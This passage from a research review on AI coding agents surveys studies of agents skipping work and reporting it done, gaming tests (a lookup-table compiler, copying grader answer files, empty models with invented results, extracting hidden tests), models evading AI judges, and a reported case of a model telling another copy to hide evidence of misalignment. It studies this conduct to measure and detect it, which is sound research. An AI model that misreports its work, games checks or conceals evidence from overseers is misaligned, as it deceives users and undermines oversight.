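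The hardest disagreement to settle is whether anything distorts the reasoning itself. Motivated reasoning should favour a particular conclusion, but theories differ about which one. If reward shapes a model's beliefs, the model should favour conclusions that scored well in training, whereas a model imitating a person should favour what that person would like to be true. Sceptics expect to find neither pattern once researchers have ruled out ordinary error.

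## Do capable agents skip work and report it as done?

Comparing an agent's report with a record of what it did can show whether it skipped work and hid it. Coding agents leave a detailed record because their software logs the files they read and the commands they run. In 2026, several research groups used such logs to study agents' reports in tests and in ordinary use.

### Five long but feasible reviews

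The most controlled evidence comes from OverclaimBench, the set of tasks on which Smyth and colleagues found overclaiming in all twelve models they tested. Earlier tests had often broken an agent's tools or withheld files to see whether it would admit failure. Smyth and colleagues wanted tasks that an agent could simply do, and wrote five:

- audit the security of a billing service (100 files)
- review the configuration of a company's computing infrastructure (100 files)
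- decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- vet a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- turn a software team's backlog into a plan for its next few weeks of work (519 files)

In each task, the agent was asked to write a one-page brief that included how it had scoped its review. The proofs took up 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models, and the material for the other tasks took up at most 27%, so a full window can't explain why those models left files unopened.

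Eight proprietary models ran in the coding products their developers sell. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, for a total of 1,140 runs.

A program measured coverage from the logs. It counted a file as opened if the output of the agent's tools contained at least one line that occurred only in that file. Files opened by subagents, which are helpers the agent starts to do part of the task, also counted. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final report with the list of files. Smyth and colleagues call the report on an incomplete review misleading if it claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap.

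Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those runs the agent falsely claimed a full review, in 213 it didn't mention that the review was incomplete, and in 152 it admitted this. The report was therefore misleading in 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, or 55% of all runs.

| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete reviews: false claim of full review | Incomplete reviews: gap not mentioned |
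|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% |
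| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 0% | 55% | 30% |

Claude Opus 5 misled least often, in 59% of its incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6-luna most often, in 96%. The models also misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim but usually didn't mention that its review was incomplete, whereas Opus 5 either said so or claimed the review was complete.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Other misleading claims were harder to spot. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had opened only 136 of them. An honest report was possible, since in another run Opus 5 stated that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named 113 unread ones as the main gap in its review.

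### What the false reports hid

Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four serious defects in each task. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that skipped files without mentioning it missed 42.0%. Agents that admitted skipping files let readers know the review was incomplete, but they missed the most defects (76.8%), partly because admissions were most common on the proofs, where the defects were hardest to find.

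Agents missed defects mainly because they had not read the relevant lines. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all of those lines had appeared in their tools' output, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Even among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

Models sometimes read a proof without checking it. In a side experiment, Smyth and colleagues gave a model just one defective proof and asked it to sign the proof off. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step correctly, without mentioning the change, and then certified the proof. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one it was given. That would also be a shortcut, but with only one proof to check, the length of the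 task would hardly explain it.

### Whether the agents could have done the work

Skipping files counts as laziness here only if the agent could have opened them, and several runs suggest that it could. GPT-5.6-luna opened every file in only 22% of its runs overall, but in one run it read every line of the billing service without help. GPT-5.6-sol once opened all 240 proofs on its own.

Six Claude and GPT models did the five tasks again in a further 1,200 runs, with one instruction changed to either require or forbid using subagents for substantial parts of the work. With subagents, the average share of files opened rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. The products could therefore do more of the work with subagents than they did without being told to use them. But subagents bring extra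 context windows and computing, so this doesn't prove that a single agent could have done as well.

Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8% because the Claude models disclosed fewer gaps. The GPT models had disclosed hardly any to begin with. But since far fewer reviews were incomplete, the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, or from 46% to about 31% of all runs.

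Delegation also makes it harder to tell what information the main agent had. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement, in its documentation for Opus 5, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A main agent that repeats a subagent's false claim has failed to check it, but may have had no record showing the claim was false.

### How far the rates carry

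These percentages come from five demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large partly because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They adjusted the tasks mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

Opening every file is also a strict standard. An agent with an independent 99% chance of opening each of 240 files would have only about a 9% chance of opening them all. Smyth and colleagues accept that targeted searches can be a reasonable way to review a large collection. The 67.9% figure therefore combines serious neglect with small gaps and reasonable use of searches. An agent that skips files for a good reason still shouldn't claim to have read everything, and agents that had read less than a tenth of the material made that claim about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

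The measure of reading errs in the agents' favour, since seeing one line of a long file counted as reading it. The judge model may also be wrong, in either direction. Smyth and colleagues had it judge each incomplete run eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of cases, but it could have made the same mistake all eight times. Most of the variation in its verdicts was over whether a report had made a false claim or only failed to mention the unfinished work, and both count as misleading.

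Smyth and colleagues consider one explanation that fits the rarity of the behaviour on short tasks. The model's training tasks may have been short enough that it always did the work it reported. Training would then have rewarded doing the work and announcing it together, and the model could have learned only that announcing completion is good. This could lead to false reports later, on tasks where the work is long but the announcement still takes one sentence. It could happen even if the grader never accepted a false report during training. Smyth and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

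The twelve models included the leading ones of mid-2026, but not newer releases such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Developers had noticed the problem by then. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work, and Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on false claims of completion.

### What developers complained about

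Ordinary use is messier than a benchmark because people change their minds and give vague instructions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents from 1,639 software projects. About 14,800 came from chat histories that developers had saved in public GitHub projects between September 2024 and April 2026. The rest came from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging in early 2026.

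A problem counted only if the developer objected to something the agent had done. A language model, GPT-5.4, picked out 29,896 possible cases, then rejected those the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

The agent reported its own work inaccurately in 22.58% of the cases and violated an explicit instruction in 38.33%, and a case could belong to more than one category. Because the cases are complaints, the 22.58% doesn't measure the share of sessions that contained a false report. It also leaves out false reports that developers believed, since they had no reason to object.

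Many of the inaccurate reports may have been honest mistakes. In a typical case, an agent says that a feature works, and the developer replies that it still fails. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine a cause from the conversation for almost half of the inaccurate reports.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of problems per developer message fell while inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them, so inaccurate reports didn't necessarily become more frequent. The growth in their share wasn't statistically significant within either kind of product, agents built into a code editor or agents run from the command line. Some of it probably came from an increase in command-line sessions, where inaccurate reports made up a larger share of the complaints.

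### A random sample of reports

To estimate how common false reports are, researchers have to examine reports that nobody complained about. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one report from each session that had one. They excluded reports that were out of scope or that they couldn't resolve, which left 435. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records before it, and another checked the result.

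They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted the record or went beyond what the record established. This test is much broader than OverclaimBench's, which counted only cases where the agent had left files unopened. A report could fail the broader test even if the agent had worked hard.

Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims from complaints that Tang and colleagues had gathered, using only cases in which the agent admitted the error when challenged. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, while only 3.8% misstated whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done." In another, an agent updated one form and said that all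 the changes were in place, though it hadn't touched other controls on the same page.

The agent that sent its work to the wrong place failed to check that the work arrived, but it had not obviously avoided any work. The unfinished page is closer to laziness. Claims of that kind, which present incomplete work as complete, were the most common type, at 32.4%. Even in those cases, it may not be possible to tell from the record whether the agent had noticed the missing part.

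After a user challenged a false claim, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The median agent time was 5.6 minutes.

Yang and colleagues warn that 37.24% describes their sample and isn't an estimate for the whole collection. They took one report per session, so reports in long sessions were less likely to be selected. The developers were early adopters working on public software, and Claude models wrote about 95% of the responses in the SWE-chat sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed. The figure is therefore weak evidence about other companies' models or private work, but it is good evidence that false reports also happen outside demanding tests.

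### Eighty files and nearly 7,000 sessions

Two user complaints became well known in 2026. In one, which Stuart Russell described to Nolan, a user gave Claude Code 80 files and asked it to go through each one, flag the problems and fix what it could. Claude said it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but the user looked more closely and found that it had opened only 11. The story is second-hand and has no log to support it, but Sonnet 5 did something similar in the run where it claimed 240 proofs after opening one.

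The other complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD. In April 2026, Laurenzo published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had stopped thinking deeply and become "lazy". PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* describes how readers linked the complaint's anonymous-looking GitHub account to Laurenzo.

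*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted by another GitHub user, benvanik (2026), appears to contain the text of the same analysis, which covers 6,852 sessions. According to a note at the top, Claude wrote it from the user's logs. The main measure, the number of files the agent read per edit, fell from 6.6 in early February to 2.0 in mid-March. Over the same period, the share of edits to files the agent hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

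The text also describes a script that stopped the agent from quitting early or disowning a problem. It caught 173 such attempts between 8 and 25 March and none before. That figure deserves less weight because the five categories listed add up to only 149, while the daily counts add up to 176. The user also wrote the script in response to the behaviour, so it may have caught nothing earlier partly because it was not yet in place.

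The analysis had linked the decline to an update that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied in a comment under the username bcherny that the update changed only the display and did not reduce the reasoning. In mid-April, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged lowering the default level of reasoning but denied that a shortage of computing power was the reason.

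Later that month Anthropic blamed three product changes. Two were the lower default and the instruction to write less, both described earlier as examples of pressure to economise. The third, introduced on 26 March, was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, it kept deleting earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, which made it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

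These changes explain only part of the decline in the logs, which end on 1 April. The instruction to write less came on 16 April, too late to affect them. The bug could have affected only the last week of the logs. The lower default took effect on 4 March, but reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February.

Something else must have contributed, and there are at least two possible causes besides a hidden cut in reasoning. Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.6, in February. The user also ran one to three sessions at once in February but five to ten, and sometimes more, in early March, across ten projects, so the agents were probably doing different work. An agent that reads less before editing hasn't necessarily skipped a requested task, and the audit didn't measure how often final reports were false. The episode mainly supports the sceptics' point that a changed setting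 can look like a change of character.

In a comment about five other transcripts, bcherny wrote that the model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as a software version number, and had been correct on the turns where it reasoned at length. According to the comment, the user had set the effort level to high, but the product let the model decide how much to reason at each turn. This fits the idea that a model may skip reasoning where it needs it.

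### Too little work and too much

People complained that chatbots were lazy before they said the same of agents. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) tried to separate what a model can do from what it does by default. They gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model requests with several parts or a set length, then repeated the requests with an added instruction to be as thorough as possible.

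When asked for a 1,000-word essay, GPT-4o wrote 326 words by default and 988 when also told to be thorough. DeepSeek wrote 130 words by default and 712 with the extra instruction. GPT-4o also left out two of the five topics in a question about quantum mechanics. When asked for at least eight challenges in AI alignment, however, GPT-4o gave five, and the instruction to be thorough made its answer slightly shorter.

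Ma and Liu conclude that the models could comply but by default didn't. Their figures support this for essay length. The evidence is weaker for missing topics, because the published results give coverage only for the default answers, and a longer answer may omit the same topics. Ma and Liu also changed the randomness of the output along with the instruction, and they report only five comparisons, on models that are now old.

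Omissions can also come from errors that add up. If a model has an independent 90% chance of following each of ten instructions, it will follow all ten only about 35% of the time. Ma and Liu cite a 2024 study by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o followed all ten about 15% of the time. A missing item is therefore weak evidence that the model was saving effort. The essay that stopped a third of the way through is better evidence, because the model could plainly have written more.

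Newer models often do the opposite, working more than a task requires. Many products have an effort setting that controls how much computing a model uses. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, varied it for eight models and looked at the tasks that each model solved at every setting. Low effort was enough for these tasks, so a model that matched its effort to the task would have stopped early at any setting. Instead, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On one set of software problems, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24, and the agent's calls to the model rose from about 15 to 28. Sun and colleagues describe effort as acting more like a fixed multiplier than a budget that the model uses as needed.

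Part of the extra work was checking. On tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both ends of the scale, its average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at the low setting, and cost more than four times as much. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting, so the result for any single task is uncertain, but the rise in cost recurred across models and benchmarks.

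Both the unopened files and the short essay can be called "laziness," since in each case the model did less than it was asked and could have done more. But this laziness can't be a general disposition to save effort, because the same generation of models double-checks work that is already right. OverclaimBench even ran its agents at a high effort setting. The stopping rule from bounded rationality doesn't fit well either, because these agents seem to distribute effort by setting and habit, and only loosely by where the task needs it.

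A model set to a higher effort level can also spend part of that effort looking for shortcuts. In the original version of those software problems, each project's history contained the accepted fix. GPT-5.6-sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most of the internet. The model still tried to find answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high. Its success rate at extra-high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

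## Do shortcuts become rarer as models improve?

Raising the effort setting made GPT-5.6-sol look up more answers, but that comparison involved only one model. Testing whether shortcuts become rarer with ability requires comparing weaker and stronger models, and the four positions predict different results. If limited computing power causes shortcuts, they should become rarer on any fixed task as models improve, because doing the task honestly gets easier, but stay common on tasks near each model's limit. If training causes them, two equally able models could differ greatly in how often they take shortcuts. Under the copying theory, the character a model plays matters more than its ability. Sceptics expect shortcuts to decline along with other mistakes.

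### A gap that shrinks with ability

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents by having them build 30 pieces of software, from a small program that reads a data format to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests that checked features one at a time. Hidden tests checked combinations of the same features, which the specification also required. Software that meets the specification should pass both sets, so the paper measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

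Both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but even the strongest models had one. Claude Code running Opus 4.6, a strong model, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. The gap also tended to grow with task size. The largest was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

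In the most blatant case, OpenAI's Codex had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier draft from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that chose between drafts kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests, much as Eurisko had promoted H59.

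Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap that could have come from limited skill rather than an attempt to cheat.

In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could have done much of that work earlier but hadn't. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed, which suggests that the agents found the work too hard. Stronger models probably have smaller gaps both because they take fewer shortcuts and because they program better, but how much each contributes is unknown.

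### Equal ability, unequal rates

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, looked for shortcuts in logs of the commands agents ran and the files they read. In one task, the agent had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the program that would check its submission, saw that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty model file with invented results.

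Thaman tested 13 models, none of them newer than Claude Opus 4.5. Six of them show the pattern:

| Model | Tasks solved | Runs with a shortcut | Runs with a shortcut, harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

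Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard versions of the tasks, while o3 took one in about every eight runs. The two models solved almost the same share of the tasks, so ability can't explain the difference. Thaman attributes it to training. RL dominated the later training of o3 and R1-Zero, whereas for the Claude 4.5 models it was one part of a broader programme aimed at safety and helpfulness.

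At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as at DeepSeek, the models that relied more on RL for reasoning took more shortcuts. These models also differ in ability and training data, so the comparison is only suggestive. At OpenAI, the shortcut rate rose from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, which on its own might suggest that shortcuts increase with ability.

### When the honest route gets longer

For the harder versions, Thaman increased the amount of data, tightened the time and memory limits, and added hidden checks, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. A typical honest solution then took 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models took shortcuts more often on the harder versions. The small increases for the two Claude 4.5 models could each be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in all 13 models.

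Thaman also linked tasks into chains in which each step depended on the output of the one before. Shortcuts were rare in chains of one or two steps, somewhat more common in chains of three or four, and much more common in chains of five. The fifth step is the first that agents can't check themselves, because the grader tests it on hidden data. This could plausibly explain the jump, but the evidence for the jump is limited because each model attempted only five chains of each length. The average rate of 8.1% at five steps is about five chains out of 65.

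Difficulty had a similar effect in science. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of AI judges decided whether each solution derived its answer or replaced an essential step with a guess, a search or a remembered formula. In one problem, for example, the task was to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until a set worked.

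Many people would call that sensible, and the instructions didn't forbid it. The study therefore measures whether a solution demonstrates the skill the problem was meant to test, and failing to do so is much less serious than cheating. By this standard, models took shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions.

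Weaker models took shortcuts more often when they were stuck. GPT-4.1 took a shortcut on 64% of the problems it failed to solve properly, compared with 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across the eleven models, the correlation between accuracy and this shortcut rate was −0.86, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

Stronger models gained more from the shortcuts they did take. Figures from Ren and colleagues imply that about 43% of Claude Opus 4.7's shortcuts led to an answer marked correct, compared with 7% of GPT-4.1's. Opus 4.7 took about a third as many shortcuts, but they led to answers marked correct on 8.9% of all problems, twice GPT-4.1's 4.4%. In training, a grader that checked only final answers would penalise most of GPT-4.1's shortcuts and reward many of Opus 4.7's.

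Newer versions of the same model mostly took fewer shortcuts. On a shared set of problems, the shortcut rate fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8, which also answered fewer problems correctly.

### One model, two very different results

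Two studies of GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026 seem to contradict each other. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested Sol and its sibling model Terra on 14 office jobs, such as coding invoices and processing refunds. The agent had to complete every item in a short queue, but one item could not be completed within the rules. The agent had a tool that would complete it, but the rules forbade using it. Neither model used the tool in any of 840 runs.

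That is weaker evidence of resistance to temptation than it sounds. In a third of the runs, using the tool would not have counted towards the goal. In most of the others, the agent had set the item aside before it learned that the tool counted. The agent learned this while the item was still open in only 30 runs. Even if those runs were independent, zero uses in 30 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 9.5%. Xu and Wu give smaller upper limits, between 3.5% and 5.2%, for each combination of model, version and reasoning level, but these include the runs with little or no temptation.

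A month earlier, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Sol on much harder software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, Sol's interim submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR uses these tasks to estimate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate for Sol depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

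| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of Sol's ability. Discarding the runs in which Sol cheated left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so Sol must have cheated in every usable run of those tasks.

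The office jobs were short and had explicit rules. Sol needed to use a tool about 16 times and had little to work out. Claude Opus 4.5 similarly took no shortcuts on Thaman's standard tasks, but it took them on half of the hard science problems and regularly left parts of Greenblatt's large projects undone. The definitions of a shortcut differ, but in each case the model took shortcuts more often when the honest route was harder for it.

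This can mislead anyone who follows one benchmark over time. Suppose a model takes shortcuts on 2% of the tasks it finds easy and 30% of those near its limit. If half of a benchmark's tasks are near its limit and the rest are easy, its overall rate is 16%. A better model with the same two rates might find only a tenth of the benchmark's tasks hard, and its overall rate would be 4.8%. Once users gave it harder work, so that half of its tasks were near its limit, the rate would return to 16%.

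Users may well do that, because the limit is moving quickly. In METR's November 2026 capability update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that public models were rapidly improving at the skills used in AI research, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure.

Difficulty may also explain why studies disagree about whether better models cheat more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the results mixed. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models, whereas ImpossibleBench found more cheating in stronger models, except among Claude models. Extra ability makes it easier to build a real database, but no honest solution can pass ImpossibleBench's coding tasks, so there it can only help a model cheat.

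Training still matters, since the Claude models were an exception on ImpossibleBench, and o3 and Opus 4.5 behaved differently on identical tasks. But models trained by the same company may not behave alike. Rogero also reports METR's finding that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, another test of software skills.

### Fewer shortcuts or better hidden ones

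If there are no false alarms, the measured rate of shortcuts is the true rate multiplied by the share that the detector catches. If 20% of solutions contain a shortcut and the detector catches 60% of them, the measured rate is 12%. If the next model's measured rate is 6%, it may take half as many shortcuts, or it may take just as many but present them so well that the detector catches only 30%.

A convincing explanation can fool a judge. Ren and colleagues' panel of judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts considered sound. In one solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. An earlier AI judge accepted this, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867. The panel missed a larger share of the shortcuts in chemistry (56%) than in mathematics (24%),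 partly because the judges often couldn't redo the chemistry.

The experts examined solutions by only one version each of GPT, Gemini and Claude Opus, so it's unclear from their labels whether the judges miss more shortcuts in newer versions. Some of the decline between versions could be because newer versions disguise their shortcuts better. The rise with Opus 4.8 is harder to dismiss, since better disguise would have lowered the figure.

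Hidden tests avoid this problem because the agent's explanation doesn't affect the result. Codex's fake compiler failed every one. But hidden tests also penalise honest failures, and they miss any shortcut that produces the right output.

Logs of an agent's actions make it easier to tell shortcuts from failures. When Thaman checked 100 runs by hand, the automatic rules for detecting shortcuts in the logs had wrongly flagged three of 50 runs and missed no shortcuts in the other 50. But the rules detect only the kinds of shortcut they describe, so a model that found a new kind would appear to have improved. Reading the chain of thought instead would miss more shortcuts, because among models that showed their reasoning, 28% of the runs with shortcuts contained no explicit justification for them.

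Researchers can also remove a shortcut and see how far the score falls, without having to detect each use of it. When Sun and colleagues removed the project histories and blocked most of the internet, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate fell, though some of that drop could reflect the loss of legitimate help from the internet. The most direct check would be for experts to examine a random sample of each model's solutions that the detector had passed. They could then estimate how many shortcuts it missed for each model and correct the comparison.

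METR was partly reassured by how easy Sol's misconduct was to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. Much less misconduct in future models could make METR more worried, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. This concern has some basis, as OpenAI had told METR about incidents including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR thinks that ruling out better concealment would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which outside evaluators don't get in an ordinary pre-release test.

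### Greenblatt's forecasts

In his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that, within a year, the behaviour he had described would be greatly reduced or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated. He was fairly confident that models would stop quitting early for no good reason, but much less sure that they would stop overselling their work.

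These forecasts allow for rising ability, since Greenblatt meant tasks that would be as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, similarly hard to check, and done with similar independence. He argued that a fixed set of tasks would mislead, for the reason the example above illustrates. He also suspected that AI companies were improving results on their existing measures of good behaviour without necessarily improving behaviour elsewhere. Even on some of those measures, results had hardly changed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, much like earlier models.

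About eight months later, the evidence counts against near-elimination. Sol's record amount of detected cheating came in June. Rogero reports that in the same month Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had a model review 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 at a set of software problems. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known answer. In OverclaimBench, all twelve models from mid-2026 overclaimed, some much more often than others.

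The OverclaimBench agents also often left files unopened, so agents were still quitting early, even though Greenblatt expected the clearest progress there. Those tasks were deliberately large, however, and none of these studies repeated Greenblatt's projects with newer models. The 45% forecast now looks too high. The 70% forecast could still come true by April 2027, partly because it requires only that the behaviour no longer be one of the main obstacles.

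Greenblatt thought similar failings would very likely persist on work that is very hard to check, where experts often disagree and checking may be almost as hard as doing the work. This is the hardest of his forecasts to test. The chemistry results suggest that AI judges miss the most shortcuts where they can't redo the work, and human experts would have the same difficulty with the problems he has in mind. A fall in the rate of detected shortcuts on such work would therefore be weak evidence against this forecast, unless experts had independently redone a sample of the work.

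## Is the reasoning bent towards a conclusion or merely mistaken?

The model that claimed to have checked that 23² × 1867 was prime may have miscalculated, or it may have settled on its answer first and then written whatever would support it. The solution would look much the same either way, so researchers have to compare many answers, and usually change something about the question, to tell error from motivated reasoning.

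Ordinary errors tend to fall on both sides of the true value. If an agent has done 60% of a job and misjudges its progress, it should report 50% about as often as 70%. An agent whose reasoning is bent towards looking successful would mostly report more than 60%. Consistently high estimates don't prove a motive, though, because a faulty tool that counts some files twice would also produce them. Changing the reward would distinguish the two causes, because the faulty tool would overcount whatever the reward.

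A motivated reasoner also leaves out the real cause of their reasoning and gives other reasons for it. The copies of o3 that broke promises to please the grader often openly described what they were doing, so their reasoning was calculating rather than motivated in this sense.

### Training a preference, then asking for the opposite

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, changed the incentive and kept the model the same. They used RL to make Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, favour one kind of answer. They then gave it written principles that favoured the opposite kind and had it reason about them before answering. They wanted to know whether the model would follow the principles or reinterpret them to fit the answer that training had rewarded. They did this in five settings:

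| Setting | Training rewarded | Principles favoured |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Complying with harmful requests | Avoiding harm |
| Risky | The safer option | The riskier option |
| Safe | The riskier option | The safer option |
| Now | The later benefit | The immediate benefit |
| Later | The immediate benefit | The later benefit |

For each training question, the model wrote 16 responses. In the HarmBench setting, another copy of Llama scored how fully each response complied. In the other four settings, a response earned one point if it recommended the rewarded option and zero otherwise. Motivated reasoning became more common in all five settings over ten rounds of training, although no score directly rewarded or penalised the reasoning.

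The Safe and Risky settings are the most informative pair because the model's errors reversed with the reward. After training that rewarded risk, the model argued its way around principles that favoured caution, and it did the same to principles that favoured risk after training that rewarded caution. Poor reading of the principles, or a general fondness for caution picked up from human text, would not explain this reversal.

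In one example from the Later setting, the principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose an immediate benefit. It stretched a principle about helpfulness to cover this choice and played down a principle about creating value, on the grounds that "I may not even need it in a year".

Howe and Carroll had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate such reasoning on a scale from fully genuine to fully motivated, and checked its ratings on 50 examples. But a single response doesn't show whether the argument or the conclusion came first. The model has to rely on signs such as strained interpretations, so it may accept a skilful excuse and mark down a clumsy but honest argument. It rated the Later example as sound. The reversal between Safe and Risky is therefore better evidence than the rating of any single response.

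The main test also made excuses rather likely, because it asked the model to state what it wanted to do before working through the principles. In a stricter version, Howe and Carroll told the model to follow the principles rigorously. The model complied more often on average, but in most settings its compliance still declined during training.

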